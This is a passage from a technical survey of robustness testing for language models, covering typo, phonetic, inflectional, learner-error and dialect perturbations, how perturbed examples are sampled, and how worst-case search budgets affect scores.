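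*Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025) introduces a more recent list, WikiTypo, built from Wikipedia revisions in six languages, with 9,370 entries for English. The list includes only pairs of words that differ by a single letter edit and contain no digits or special characters.

That rule finds typos, but it also finds any other edit that changes one letter. One French entry turns *veux* into *veut*, which is a conjugation error. The rule also excludes *enuff*, which is more than one edit away from *enough*.

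### Natural and synthetic errors on recent models

In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025) tested six open models on four sets of maths problems. WikiTypo errors reduced accuracy by about 8% on average. Accuracy fell less with random punctuation marks, even at the heaviest setting, and with a benchmark of typos that an attack had selected to cause failures. Alavi and colleagues conclude that human typos are the most persistent source of errors.

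One of their examples suggests another explanation. In the original problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18. In the perturbed version, she "bakes muffins por heir friends every days Width four". The model failed to subtract the four eggs and answered 26.

About 40% of the words in this problem had changed, and some of the changes, such as *she* to *The* and *with* to *Width*, are hardly typing errors. Someone may once have made each of these edits on Wikipedia, but nobody would make them all in one message. The program chose them without using the sentence's context, and so removed the clue that the muffins use up four of the eggs. Alavi and colleagues don't report matching the share of altered words between WikiTypo and the other conditions, so the higher losses with WikiTypo may partly reflect a larger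 share of altered words.

Zhao and colleagues used equal typo rates when they compared WikiTypo with MulTypo on their Gemma model. The model scored lower with WikiTypo in 13 of 15 combinations of task and rate. In their figures, MulTypo was milder than both WikiTypo and the layout-blind typos in 12 of the 15, although they describe its effect as generally between the other two. They also mention that some WikiTypo entries replace a word with one that has a different meaning, which could explain part of WikiTypo's effect.

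In an older experiment described in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, however, synthetic misspellings were slightly more harmful on average than natural ones. Researchers collected the natural ones by having people retype questions without correcting their mistakes.

The results are easier to reconcile if the two kinds of "natural" data are considered separately. Retyped questions contain keyboard slips in the sentences where they occurred. An edit-history list mixes slips with misspellings, grammatical corrections and changes of wording, and a program inserts them into sentences other people wrote. So the evidence that real slips are milder than random ones is fairly consistent, while the heavy losses with WikiTypo are weak evidence about slips. A tester using such a list should remove the pairs in which both words are correct, or report them separately.

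### Misspellings by sound

A list covers only words that someone has already misspelled. To misspell other words by sound, a program needs rules for which letters can stand for the same sound. It can convert a word into its pronunciation and then find other ways to spell that pronunciation. *LipSpell* (2026), a spelling corrector that works partly by sound, gives a Portuguese example in which the misspelling *dijitara* is pronounced exactly like the correct *digitara*. MulTypo can't replace *g* with *j* because *h* lies between them on the keyboard.

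Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, wrote separate programs for different causes of misspelling. One imitates documented errors by native speakers and learners, such as confusing certain letters, and adds some random typos. Another adds phonetic guesses to these, turning "Translate this" into "Tranzlate thees". A third replaces letters at random, as a control.

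They perturbed the instructions and left the sentence to be translated clean, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues did. This tests whether a model still understands the request, which it mostly did. Scores usually fell because the model added text, such as an announcement that the translation follows, rather than because it translated worse. A person could ignore that text, but the automatic scoring counts it as part of the translation.

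A setting of 0.2 does different amounts of damage in different programs, so Schmidtová and colleagues compared prompts by their similarity to the original. They then calculated the correlation between that similarity and translation quality. A correlation of 1 would mean that quality fell in a straight line as similarity fell. The correlation was 0.77 for random letters, 0.75 for phonetic errors and 0.49 for documented errors. They treat these figures as rates of damage, but a correlation only measures how regular the decline is, and it could be the same whether quality fell by 2 points or by 20.

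The spelling operation in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces a word with a similar dictionary word half the time and with a non-word misspelling the other half. Learners make both kinds of error, but a dictionary word can change the sentence's meaning. A single score for the operation therefore combines failures to recognise a misspelled word with reasonable readings of a different word.

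### Variant spellings

Regional spelling variants can be generated from a list of matched pairs. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. Of these, 1,538 differ in spelling, such as *defense* and *defence*, and 275 differ in vocabulary. A spelling test should use only the spelling pairs, or it will also test British vocabulary.

Variant spellings need a different test distribution from slips. Slips can be placed at random, because a typist who slips in one word may well get the next one right. But someone who writes *colour* will usually write *defence* as well, so the operation should change every eligible word in the message. Most messages then have only one perturbed version. Changing half the words at random would produce a mixture that few people write.

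Deliberate spellings such as *thru* also need a list, but their effect may not show up in accuracy. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) compared how people and language models rate non-standard spellings on three social attributes. All the models did well when asked for the standard form of each spelling, so they could identify the intended words. Their ratings still varied with the spelling, in ways that correlated with people's ratings. The correlation was weaker for made-up words, which suggests that the models were responding to more than a departure from the standard form. A system that grades essays or screens job applicants could therefore interpret every word correctly and still treat the writer differently because of the spelling. To detect this, a tester has to compare the marks or decisions the same text receives in each spelling.

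## Grammar: inflection changes, learner errors and dialect rules

Suppose the shop's support desk receives the message "The courier need a signature". A program that varies inflection can produce it by replacing *needs* with another form of the verb. A program modelled on learners' essays can also produce it, about as often as learners leave off the *-s*. So can a program that imitates African American English, in which a verb doesn't have to change form after *he*, *she* or *it*.

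All three distributions can produce this sentence, but its probability differs between them, and so do the other changes likely to appear with it. The inflection program might also turn *signature* into *signatures*, while the learner program might drop *a*. A tester who reports a score for "grammar" therefore has to say which distribution the perturbed examples came from.

### Morpheus and the most damaging inflections

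Inflections are the changes in a word's form that mark number, tense and similar properties. People who speak English as a second language often omit or confuse them, and several dialects inflect words differently from standard English. A year before the 2021 paper on reliability testing, Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *It's Morphin' Time!*, built a worst-case test of this dimension. Their algorithm, Morpheus, needs a sentence, its correct answer and a model it can query. It works as follows:

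1. It labels each word with its class, such as noun or verb.
2. At the first noun, verb or adjective, it lists the word's inflected forms and keeps those that belong to the same class.
3. It tries each form in the sentence and measures the model's loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct answer.
4. It keeps the form with the highest loss, if that is higher than before, and moves on to the next eligible word.
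5. It stops once the model's score on the example reaches zero. If that doesn't happen, it makes a second pass from the last word to the first.

In symbols, Morpheus tries to find

x′ = arg max L(y, f(x_c))

where x_c ranges over the inflected versions of the source example, y is the correct answer, f(x_c) is the model's output and L is the loss. A sentence with five eligible words and four forms of each has 4⁵ = 1,024 versions. One pass of Morpheus tests at most 20 of them, so it is fast but can miss the worst combination.

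In one example, Morpheus changed the question "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" to "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", and BERT's answer changed from "2018" to no answer.

The restriction on word class is meant to preserve meaning. In "There's a jumping duck", *duck* is a noun, so Morpheus can replace it with *ducks* but not *ducked*. Without the restriction, scores fell by roughly another 10% of their original value, which Tan and colleagues attribute to changed meanings rather than further weaknesses in the models.

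They also ran a random baseline, which inflects every eligible word without querying the model. The first three rows below show F1 scores on questions about a passage. F1 measures how much a model's answer overlaps with the correct one, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last row shows BLEU scores for English–French translation.

| Model | Clean | Random inflections | Morpheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on answerable questions only | 93.1 | 90.9 | 82.8 |
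| BERT, trained with unanswerable questions too | 81.2 | 74.1 | 57.5 |
| SpanBERT, trained with unanswerable questions too | 88.5 | 84.9 | 69.5 |
| Transformer-big, translation | 43.2 | 30.4 | 20.6 |

All the test questions in the first three rows had answers. BERT did much worse when its training had included unanswerable questions, because it then tended to treat an unusual inflection as a sign that the passage held no answer. In one case, changing two inflections led the translation model to output an unrelated sentence about Nicolas Sarkozy, the former French president.

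The translation scores probably exaggerate the problem. Morpheus turned "Intersex children pose ethical dilemma" into "Intersex child posing ethical dilemma", but the French reference translation still had the plural. A system that correctly translated *child* as singular would lose points for it.

Morpheus also selects inflections by how much they hurt a model's performance, whether or not anyone would write them. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and that some of the results were unrealistic. For instance, their class restriction didn't protect names, so *Fox News* could become *Foxes News*.

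They asked crowdworkers who could have written a sample of the damaging examples: a native speaker, an experienced second-language speaker, a beginner, or no human. For the question-answering examples, native speakers of US English chose "no human" 14% of the time and "beginner" 32% of the time. An unrestricted group of workers chose "no human" 6% of the time and "beginner" 17% of the time. Changes from *is* or *are* to *am* or *been* accounted for 48% of the implausible examples. A tester could remove many of the implausible examples with a rule for the verb *be*, but the ratings wouldn't show how often people make the remaining changes.

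### Error types taken from learners' essays

Testers can get those frequencies from a learner corpus, a collection of texts by language learners in which annotators have marked and corrected the errors. NUCLE, the National University of Singapore's corpus of student essays, has about 59,800 sentences and 27 error tags. In the sentence "Will the child blame the parents after he growing up?", an annotator changed *growing* to *grows*. Each correction shows what an annotator thinks the student should have written.

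Yin, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, reversed these corrections to put errors into clean text. They selected eight frequent error types and gave each a confusion set, which is a group of words or forms that can replace one another:

| Error type | Possible edit | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Article or determiner | Replace, insert or delete *a*, *an* or *the* | Counts in NUCLE |
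| Preposition | Replace, insert or delete a word such as *in*, *at* or *for* | Counts in NUCLE |
| Linking word | Replace, insert or delete a word such as *but* or *therefore* | Counts in NUCLE |
| Noun number | Exchange singular and plural | Only one alternative |
| Subject–verb agreement | Add or remove the ending in *needs* | Only one alternative |
| Verb form | Use another tense or participle | Equal weights |
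| Word choice | Use one of ten synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database | Equal weights |
| Word order | Swap an adverb with a neighbouring word | Only one alternative |

To sample an error, the program parses the sentence and draws an error type in proportion to its frequency in NUCLE. It then picks a place where that type is possible and draws the replacement from the confusion set. The choices of type, place and replacement are the three factors in the earlier formula for a test distribution.

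Suppose 20% of errors involve prepositions, and learners who get *at* wrong write *in* 60% of the time. "The courier came to my house at noon" has two prepositions, each equally likely to be chosen, so "in noon" has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06.

Yin and colleagues also ran worst-case tests, in which search algorithms chose the errors. They measured how often the errors made a model fail on examples it had originally got right. When BERT had to decide whether two sentences were paraphrases, it failed on 3.7% of these examples with sampled errors and 31.3% with errors chosen by a simple search. For RoBERTa, the figures were 3.0% and 20.5%. The search changed about 8% of the words, compared with 14.5% for sampling.

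Even the sampled errors were more than twice as dense as the students' own, which affect about 6% of the words in a NUCLE sentence. The mix of error types came from the corpus, but the perturbation rate did not.

Yin and colleagues ranked error types by how often the search used them in successful attacks. For BERT on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, word choice errors came first with 1,129 uses and agreement errors second with 538. Preposition errors were used 178 times and noun number errors 128 times.

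But word choice also gave the search the most options, since many words have synonyms and each site had up to ten. Those synonyms came from WordNet, so the error type that looked most harmful was also the least connected to what learners write. Comparing agreement with noun number is more informative because both errors usually add or remove an *s*, although a sentence may have different numbers of nouns and present-tense verbs.

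### One error per sentence

Such comparisons are easier with a fixed number of errors. In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) took a set of European Parliament speeches and put one error into each sentence that had a suitable place for it. They made separate versions for article, preposition and noun-number errors. They drew replacement articles and prepositions from statistics on learner errors for English, and with equal probability for French.

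COMET uses a trained model to score translations, and its scores track human judgments better than BLEU's do. M2M100, a model that translates between 100 languages, had a COMET score of 76.0 when translating clean English into Spanish. Its score fell to 75.1 when the English contained a noun-number error, 74.8 with an article error and 74.6 with a preposition error. These losses are small, but each sentence had at most one wrong word.

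Issam and colleagues then trained the models further, either on clean text or on text with errors. M2M100's loss from article errors fell from 1.15 points to 0.99 after training on clean text and to 0.03 after training on article errors. The clean-text result shows that extra training on parliamentary speeches accounts for little of the improvement. The loss from preposition errors was still 0.28 points after training on those errors.

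They also examined the models' internal representations of the wrong word. Through roughly the first half of the layers that process the source sentence, the grammatical error became easier to detect from these representations. Across all these layers, the representation moved closer to that of the correct word.

Their program found articles and prepositions by matching strings, which can't distinguish a preposition from the same word in another role. The *on* in "The parcel is on the table" is a preposition, but in "Please carry on" it is part of the verb. Replacing it there produces a different kind of error that might change the verb's meaning.

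### Learner errors in tests of language models

*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors* tests five open language models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on input containing determiner, preposition, verb and spelling errors. These four types account for 37% to 43% of the corrections in three learner corpora, including NUCLE, and the paper's program mixes them in the proportions found there.

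The program has a better way of setting the rate than earlier ones. English has more nouns than prepositions, so "change 20% of the eligible words" alters different amounts of text for different error types. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* instead defines the error rate as

ε = d(x, x′) / n

where d counts the words the program inserts, deletes or replaces, and n is the number of words it is allowed to touch. The program adjusts the share of eligible words it changes until the average ε is within one percentage point of the target, which is 5%, 10%, 20% or 30%. Preposition and verb errors at the 10% level therefore alter the same amount of text.

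One of the benchmarks, WinoBias, tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to interpret a pronoun. In "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him", *him* refers to the housekeeper, although carpenters are stereotypically male and housekeepers female. Each sentence has a counterpart with the opposite pronoun, here *her*, where the stereotype gives the right answer. The program makes identical edits to both sentences, so a difference in the model's performance on them can't come from one having worse errors.

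At the 30% level, the largest model's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 90.9% when the stereotype pointed to the right answer, and from 90.0% to 78.7% when it pointed to the wrong one. The gap between the two accuracies, the benchmark's measure of bias, grew from 6.7 to 12.2 points. It also grew for the other four models. The proposed explanation is that errors make the sentence's structure harder to follow, so the models rely on the stereotype instead.

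At equal error rates, preposition errors increased this bias more than any other type did, and more than the four types combined. Determiner errors had the least effect. A wrong preposition can change how the parts of a sentence relate to each other, while a missing article usually doesn't.

The higher levels are harder to interpret. Learner corpora typically have errors in 10% to 20% of their words, spread over many types, so nobody writes text in which 20% of the words have preposition errors and everything else is correct. Most sentences don't have that many prepositions, so the program presumably has to insert extra ones to reach 20%. The researchers did not ask human judges whether the errors were realistic or compare them with learners' own texts. They also mention features that their rules may miss, such as word order carried over from a writer's first language.

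### Dialect rules

A learner corpus pairs each departure from standard English with a correction. Dialect features are not errors to correct, so a program needs a description of how the dialect's speakers form sentences.

In *VALUE* (2022), Ziems, Chen and colleagues wrote such a program for African American English. It has 11 grammatical rules, taken from the linguistics literature, and a list of 1,988 word pairs learned from tweets. One rule drops forms of *be*, so that "We are better than before" becomes "We better than before". Another removes the possessive ending, as in "Rolanda bed".

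The program uses word classes and the grammatical relations between words to find where a rule can apply. The rule for negative concord, which expresses a single negation with two negative words, requires a negated verb whose object is indefinite. "He doesn't have a camera" can become "He don't have no camera", but the rule doesn't apply to "He doesn't have the camera". Rules can still apply where they shouldn't, for example by removing the possessive ending from the brand name *Reese's Pieces*, which is an error in any dialect.

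The successor project, *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022), is much larger. It uses the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), in which linguists have rated how common 235 grammatical features are in more than 70 varieties of English. Multi-VALUE has rules for 189 of these features and covers 50 dialects.

Some of its rules restructure the sentence. To imitate a passive construction in Colloquial Singapore English, the program takes the subject of an ordinary passive, then adds *give*, whoever performed the action, and the base form of the verb, in that order. "My parcel was opened by the neighbour" would become "My parcel give the neighbour open".

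Multi-VALUE converts eWAVE's ratings into probabilities:

| Rating of the feature in the dialect | Probability of applying it |
|---|---|
| Pervasive or obligatory | 100% |
| Neither pervasive nor rare | 60% |
| Rare | 30% |
| Absent, or no information | 0% |

Suppose a message has one site each for a pervasive, a middling and a rare dialect feature. If the program applies them independently, with probabilities 1, 0.6 and 0.3, all three appear with probability 0.18. The first two appear without the third with probability 0.42, the first and third without the second with 0.12, and the first alone with 0.28. The original wording has probability zero, although a speaker of the dialect could easily write it.

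Ziems and colleagues call these probabilities heuristic. A rating describes how widespread a feature is in a dialect, but the program uses it as the chance that the feature appears at a given site. For a rare feature, 30% is probably far too high.

### What speakers accepted, and how models scored

For VALUE, African American English speakers in Atlanta compared 2,556 original sentences with their transformed versions, with three speakers judging each pair. They validated ten of the eleven rules. For each of these, the majority accepted 91% to 98% of the changes, but acceptance was unanimous for only 58% to 85%, depending on the rule.

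For Multi-VALUE, 72 speakers of ten dialects judged about 19,000 pairs. The published accuracies cover 92 of the 189 rules, and all but two of those rules were right at least 85% of the time. Twenty-nine of the speakers spoke Chicano English, but only one spoke urban African American English.

High accuracy for single rules doesn't guarantee acceptable sentences. If every rule is right 95% of the time and a sentence undergoes eight independent changes, all eight are right only 66% of the time (0.95⁸). Speakers accepted 82.7% of the transformations into Chicano English but only 66.1% of those into Indian English. Ziems and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger number of dialect features in the Indian English versions.

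These speakers also rewrote or removed the changes they rejected, which gave a second test set for the two dialects. The table shows BERT's F1 scores in a test of conversational questions about a passage, where only the questions were in dialect:

| Questions in | Generated by rules | Corrected by speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 77.2 | – |
| Chicano English | 76.6 | 76.7 |
| Appalachian English | 74.4 | – |
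| Urban African American English | 71.2 | – |
| Indian English | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| Colloquial Singapore English | 61.5 | – |

After training on synthetic Singapore English, BERT scored 74.7 on the Singapore questions, up from 61.5. Missing prepositions and relative clauses marked with *one* were both frequent in the Singapore version, so Ziems and colleagues suspect they caused most of the original drop in score.

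VALUE's smaller set of rules had smaller effects. RoBERTa classified 94.6% of film reviews correctly in standard English. Its accuracy fell to 93.2% when the grammatical rules were applied and to 92.4% when the vocabulary changes were added.

Ziems and colleagues also tested VALUE's features one at a time. They took MNLI examples that RoBERTa had answered correctly and counted how many it got wrong after they added a feature. Negative concord caused failures in 6.9% of 625 examples and uninflected verbs in 2.9% of 1,526. Negative inversion, as in "don't no suffering last forever", had the highest rate, at 9.1%, but it applied to only 11 examples, so that rate reflects a single failure.

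### Language models as rewriters

Writing 189 rules by hand takes a long time, and rules don't capture everything that distinguishes one way of writing from another. A language model can rewrite text faster, but it may change more than the tester asked for. When Ziems and colleagues tried one for VALUE, its output was more varied than the rules', but it invented some details and left out others.

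*Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tries to control the language model by giving it one feature at a time. Following a guideline for each feature, the model checks whether the sentence has a suitable place for the change and, if so, makes it. A second model checks that the meaning is unchanged, and the program keeps only the changes that pass. The features for 18 dialects are those with the highest rating in eWAVE. Another 20 varieties imitate learners with ten first languages at two levels of proficiency.

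They rewrote six benchmarks and tested seven language models. The largest fall in accuracy was 12.5% for a dialect and 46.3% for a variety of learner English. The models seem to handle dialects better than learner errors, but the comparison is uneven. The learner versions also replace difficult words with simpler ones, unlike the dialect versions. On one set of school science questions, the program changed 94.5% in the learner versions and 69.7% in the dialect versions, so the dialect results include more unchanged questions, which can't reveal a problem.

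The feature-by-feature method still produces errors. A rule that gives irregular nouns a regular plural turned *fish* into *fishs*, which looks more like a misspelling than a dialect form. In a maths problem, one rule made plural nouns singular and another dropped prepositions, which together reduced "twice as many cars as Robert" to "twice many car Robert". A person could probably still work out the meaning, but a model that fails on it may have had trouble reconstructing the comparison rather than trouble with grammar in general.

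Liu and colleagues took their learner English from Trans-EnV, so their results for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 reflect changes in vocabulary as well as grammar. When they added typing errors, scores often fell further than with either change alone, but the total loss was typically smaller than the two separate losses combined. Adding the losses from separate spelling and grammar tests would therefore usually overestimate the harm to someone who makes both kinds of mistake.

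*Lost in Translation* gives the rewriting model more freedom by having it translate real Chinese prompts into English at set levels for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics. When 34 open models answered 5,000 of these prompts, they rarely repeated the misspellings and grammatical mistakes, but prompts with weaker vocabulary or organisation got answers that were weaker in the same respects. *Lost in Translation* reports that a one-point improvement on a scale went with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality, on a five-point scale. Asking for a lower level on one scale also affected others, so the study is better evidence about fluency as a whole than about grammar.

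### Whose grammar counts as correct

Yin and colleagues would classify "The courier need a signature" as an agreement error, while VALUE treats the same verb form as a regular part of African American English. Linguists hold that a dialect has its own rules and that a sentence that follows them is grammatical in that dialect. Prescriptivists instead judge every sentence against an educated standard.

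The speakers who worked on VALUE objected to the word "acceptability" in their instructions because it recalled a long history of people calling their dialect incorrect. Ziems and colleagues instead asked whether the words and their order "make sense", and explained that this meant following consistent rules. Early disagreements came mostly from different views about what was awkward to say in a given situation, so the speakers helped design a second scale, from "not very cool" to "cool", to separate social judgment from grammar.

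Annotators decide what needs correcting in a learner corpus, so its error labels reflect standard English. NUCLE's essays come from Singapore, where many people also speak Colloquial Singapore English. The paper that introduced Morpheus lists "It look very cheap" as an example of that dialect. If a student wrote this in an essay, an annotator could mark an agreement error, and the corpus wouldn't show whether the student was following the dialect's grammar or hadn't mastered the standard one.

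*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, adopts the prescriptive standard. Many of its items contain mistakes that native speakers often make. Language models that translated well were close to chance at deciding whether a sentence was correct, and they more often accepted a mistake than rejected a correct sentence. *M-GATE* attributes this to the models' training text, where such mistakes are also common.

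Someone who needs a proofreader would call this a failure, but the models are arguably right about some of the items if a form used by many native speakers counts as part of the language. The scores can't settle this, because the answer key already marks those forms as errors.

A support desk doesn't have to decide whether "The courier need a signature" is an error, since the sentence should lead to the same action whether its author is a learner or a dialect speaker. A system that marks grammar exercises does have to decide, so its testers need to state the standard in advance. Otherwise they may count verb forms that are regular in a speaker's dialect as errors that the system was right to penalise. Outcomes other than accuracy also matter. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors* cites research in which language models made worse judgments about people's employability and criminality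 when the text was in African American English.

### Is synthetic dialect too dense?

The main objection to rule-based dialect is that it puts too many features into each sentence. Dialect speakers don't use every feature at every opportunity, and how many they use depends on whom they are addressing and how they want to come across. VALUE applies its rules wherever it can, and Ziems and colleagues concede that the result "may appear exaggerated". Multi-VALUE's probabilities reduce the density of the less common features, but they are the same whether the text is a message to a friend or a complaint to a bank.

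The choice of features is also less well supported for writing than for speech. Most of the evidence comes from linguists' interviews with speakers, and the linguists decided how to spell what they heard. Some of VALUE's speakers disliked *dey*, the literature's spelling for *there are*, and suggested *dey're*. A model that fails on *dey* may be failing on a spelling that few people use.

Ziems and colleagues reply that testers can adjust the density and run the same test with few features and with many. If a system fails only when every sentence contains five or six features, the result is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary messages. They also argue that dense text gives a lower bound on performance, so a system should do at least as well with real speakers. The Indian English results fit this, since BERT scored 70.8 on the synthetic questions and 72.3 on the corrected ones.

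VALUE's own results don't support a general lower bound. RoBERTa scored 92.4% on synthetic film reviews and 92.0% on reviews in the test set that speakers had checked. On MNLI, the corresponding scores were 82.8% and 82.1%. These small differences may mean nothing, because the two sets contain different sentences. A program can also leave out whatever causes a system the most trouble. For example, Multi-VALUE doesn't vary vocabulary.

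Speakers have checked the program's output, but their approval shows only that a sentence is possible in the dialect, not that anyone would have chosen to write it, or how often. They started from sentences that the program had already transformed, and they could simply approve them. In VALUE's checked version of MNLI, 3,489 of the 4,419 items are approved synthetic sentences and 930 are speakers' own translations.

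This doesn't fully answer the question in the 2021 reliability paper of whether anyone can guarantee that generated text stays within a dialect. Speakers' judgments make a rule less likely to produce something foreign to the dialect, but they can't rule it out for every sentence. Both VALUE papers recommend that developers also test their systems on text from the setting where people will use them, which for the support desk means messages that speakers of the dialect wrote to the shop.

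## Sampling perturbed examples in context

Operations determine which perturbed examples a dimension can produce. For each source example, the program must then choose which of these, and how many, to run through the system. Tan and colleagues give a short general procedure for this in Algorithm 1 of their paper.

### Algorithm 1, line by line

The tester supplies a distribution for the dimension, a system M, a set of source examples, a desired output y′ for each one, and a scoring function S. If the dimension shouldn't affect the answer, y′ is the source example's original answer. For each source example x, the program then does the following:

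1. It draws a set C of candidates, which are perturbed examples it may keep.
2. It runs the system on the candidates and scores each output against y′.
3. In an average-case test, it records the mean score and keeps all the candidates. In a worst-case test, it records the lowest score and keeps only the candidate that produced it.

At the end, the program averages the recorded scores over all n source examples:

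average case = (1/n) Σ mean S(y′, M(x_c))

worst case = (1/n) Σ min S(y′, M(x_c))

The sum runs over the source examples, and the mean or minimum over the candidates x_c in C. The program also returns the examples it kept, so an auditor can inspect them.

As printed, the sampling call takes only the distribution of inputs and omits the source example. Suppose x is "They delivered my parcel to the wrong address" and the desired output is "wrong address". A program that followed this line literally could draw another customer's misspelled request for a refund. The system would then score zero for correctly answering "refund", because the desired output would still be "wrong address".

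Tan and colleagues evidently mean altered versions of x, since they describe the method as perturbing an input. The call should therefore draw from P_d(x′ | x), the test distribution for that sentence. This keeps the desired output valid and lets the tester compare each result with the system's result on the clean sentence. The call also needs the number of candidates, k, which the printed algorithm omits and which greatly affects worst-case scores.

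### Which sites are eligible

A program should alter only the part of the input that a user would have written. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes a typo program that first marks the region of the prompt it may alter, then lists the tokens there that contain at least one letter, and only then applies a corruption probability. For maths and knowledge questions, the region is the text of the problem, as in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. For programming tasks, it is the written description inside the code. A typo in the code itself could break the code, and that failure would not show how the model handles misspelled instructions.

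Within that region, the choice of sites can change the result even with the same operation. In *NoiseQA*, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) added keyboard typos to questions about a passage. BERT's F1 score fell by 6.7 points when they altered all the function words, such as articles and pronouns, and by 11.7 points when they altered all the nouns and adjectives. The number of altered words may have differed between the two versions, but a program that picks sites without regard to word class will mix the two effects in a proportion that depends on how common each class is in the text.

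Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, found that the location of an edit also mattered when the edits were real. They replaced passages from reading tests with later versions from Wikipedia's edit history. The sentence with the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the cases where an edit made at least one model fail, compared with 71.5% of the cases where every model still answered correctly. The kind of edit made no clear difference.

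### How many sites to change

Testers set the amount of change in three common ways: as a share of the words, as a fixed number of edits, or as a share of the eligible sites. The choice matters because texts differ in how many sites they have. Take a grammar dimension that consists of leaving out articles, and two messages to the shop:

- The driver left the parcel at the door.
- My parcel has still not arrived and nobody at your office will answer the phone today.

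The message about the driver has eight words and three articles. The message about the phone has sixteen words and one article.

| Setting | Message about the driver | Message about the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 12.5% of words | One article missing | Two errors required, but only one possible |
| One edit per message | One of three articles missing | The only article missing |
| Each article dropped with probability 50% | 1.5 missing on average; unchanged 12.5% of the time | 0.5 missing on average; unchanged 50% of the time |

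A rate per word gives every text the same density of errors, which helps when comparing dimensions, but some texts have too few eligible sites to reach it. A fixed number of edits measures the harm one error does, but it guarantees an error in a message with only one eligible site, where a real writer might well have made no mistake. A rate per eligible site comes closest to how a person writes, because someone who drops half their articles will make more mistakes in a message that needs more articles.

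When errors are introduced at a rate per site, texts that are long or rich in the feature contain most of the errors. Suppose a test has equal numbers of messages like these two, and that a missing article causes a failure 4% of the time in the first kind and 20% of the time in the second. Three quarters of the articles are in messages like the one about the driver. The failure rate is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 20% = 8% if every site counts equally, but 12% if every message does. Algorithm 1 counts every source example equally, which suits a shop that wants to give equal weight to each customer rather than each article. Weights on individual words, like the ones Zhao and colleagues use for typos, only affect where in a message an error falls.

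### Errors that occur together

A program that alters each word independently spreads errors too evenly, because some people make many mistakes and others hardly any. If every word has a 10% chance of an error, 35% of ten-word messages have no errors (0.9¹⁰) and 7% have three or more. If instead half the writers make no errors and the other half misspell 20% of their words, the overall rate is still 10%, but 55% of messages have no errors and 16% have three or more.

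Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, built this variation into a program called KaziText. They measured how much the error rate varied between sentences in texts that annotators had corrected. For each new sentence, KaziText draws an error rate from that distribution and then draws the errors.

Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, did the same with dialect features in Korean, because a fixed intensity made the text more uniform than real dialect. Neither this change nor two other refinements of the rules appreciably improved the models trained on the text. Varying the intensity may matter more in a test, since messages with many errors are the most likely to cause failures.

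### The search budget of a worst-case test

For a worst-case test, Tan and colleagues require only a list of possible perturbations. That list is enough if the program tries every possibility, but this is rarely practical. A sixteen-word message with ten possible misspellings of each word has 11¹⁶ versions, or about 46 quadrillion. The program therefore has to try a sample, and the result depends on the size of the sample.

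Let q be the probability that the system fails on one candidate. A worst-case test counts the source example as correct only if the system gets all k candidates right. If the failures are independent, the probability of that is

A(k) = (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.02, worst-case accuracy is 0.98⁵ = 90.4% for 5 candidates and 0.98⁵⁰ = 36.4% for 50. The system and its average-case accuracy of 98% are the same in both tests.

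This is a problem for Tan and colleagues' recommendation to set the passing threshold as a difference between average-case and worst-case performance. Here the difference is 7.6 percentage points with 5 candidates and 61.6 with 50, so a developer could pass the test by trying fewer candidates. Using different numbers of candidates also distorts comparisons between dimensions. If a tester tries 50 misspellings of each message but only 5 changes to its articles, the system will seem much worse at handling misspellings even if it is equally likely to fail on any one candidate of either kind.

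Some sentences are harder than others, so real failures aren't independent in this simple way. If half the source examples fail on each candidate with probability 4% and the other half never fail, the average failure rate is still 2%, but worst-case accuracy with 50 candidates is 56.5%. If 2% of the source examples fail on every candidate and the rest on none, worst-case accuracy is 98% however many candidates the program tries. For a given average failure rate, worst-case accuracy is lowest when all sentences are equally hard. How the score falls as k grows therefore indicates whether failures are spread across many sentences or concentrated in a few.

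Frequencies also affect a worst-case test that relies on random draws. In the earlier invented example, people write *dekivered* for *delivered* in 5% of their misspellings. Ten draws include it at least once 40% of the time at the real frequencies, but 98% of the time if the three misspellings on the list are equally likely. Two testers with the same list can therefore report different worst-case scores for a system that fails only on *dekivered*.

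Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only when the search budgets are equal and stated. The budget should count distinct candidates, since trying the same misspelling twice adds nothing. The search method also has to be the same. Morpheus uses the model's loss to decide which inflection to keep, so twenty of its queries will usually hurt performance more than twenty random draws. If some messages have only four possible candidates, the tester can compare dimensions at a budget of four, or report the score at several budgets.

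### Estimating frequencies from user text

For an average-case test, the tester needs to know what the intended users write. Náplava and colleagues estimated this from collections of text with corrections, using eight broad types of change, including spelling, capital letters, word endings, punctuation and word order. They counted how often each type occurred in the writing of a particular group and stored the results as a profile for that group. The share of tokens (here, words and punctuation marks) that needed correcting varied a great deal:

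| Writers | Tokens with an error |
|---|---|
| Native English-speaking students | 4.7% |
| Learners of English, three collections | 6.6% to 11.7% |
| Native Czech-speaking students | 5.8% |
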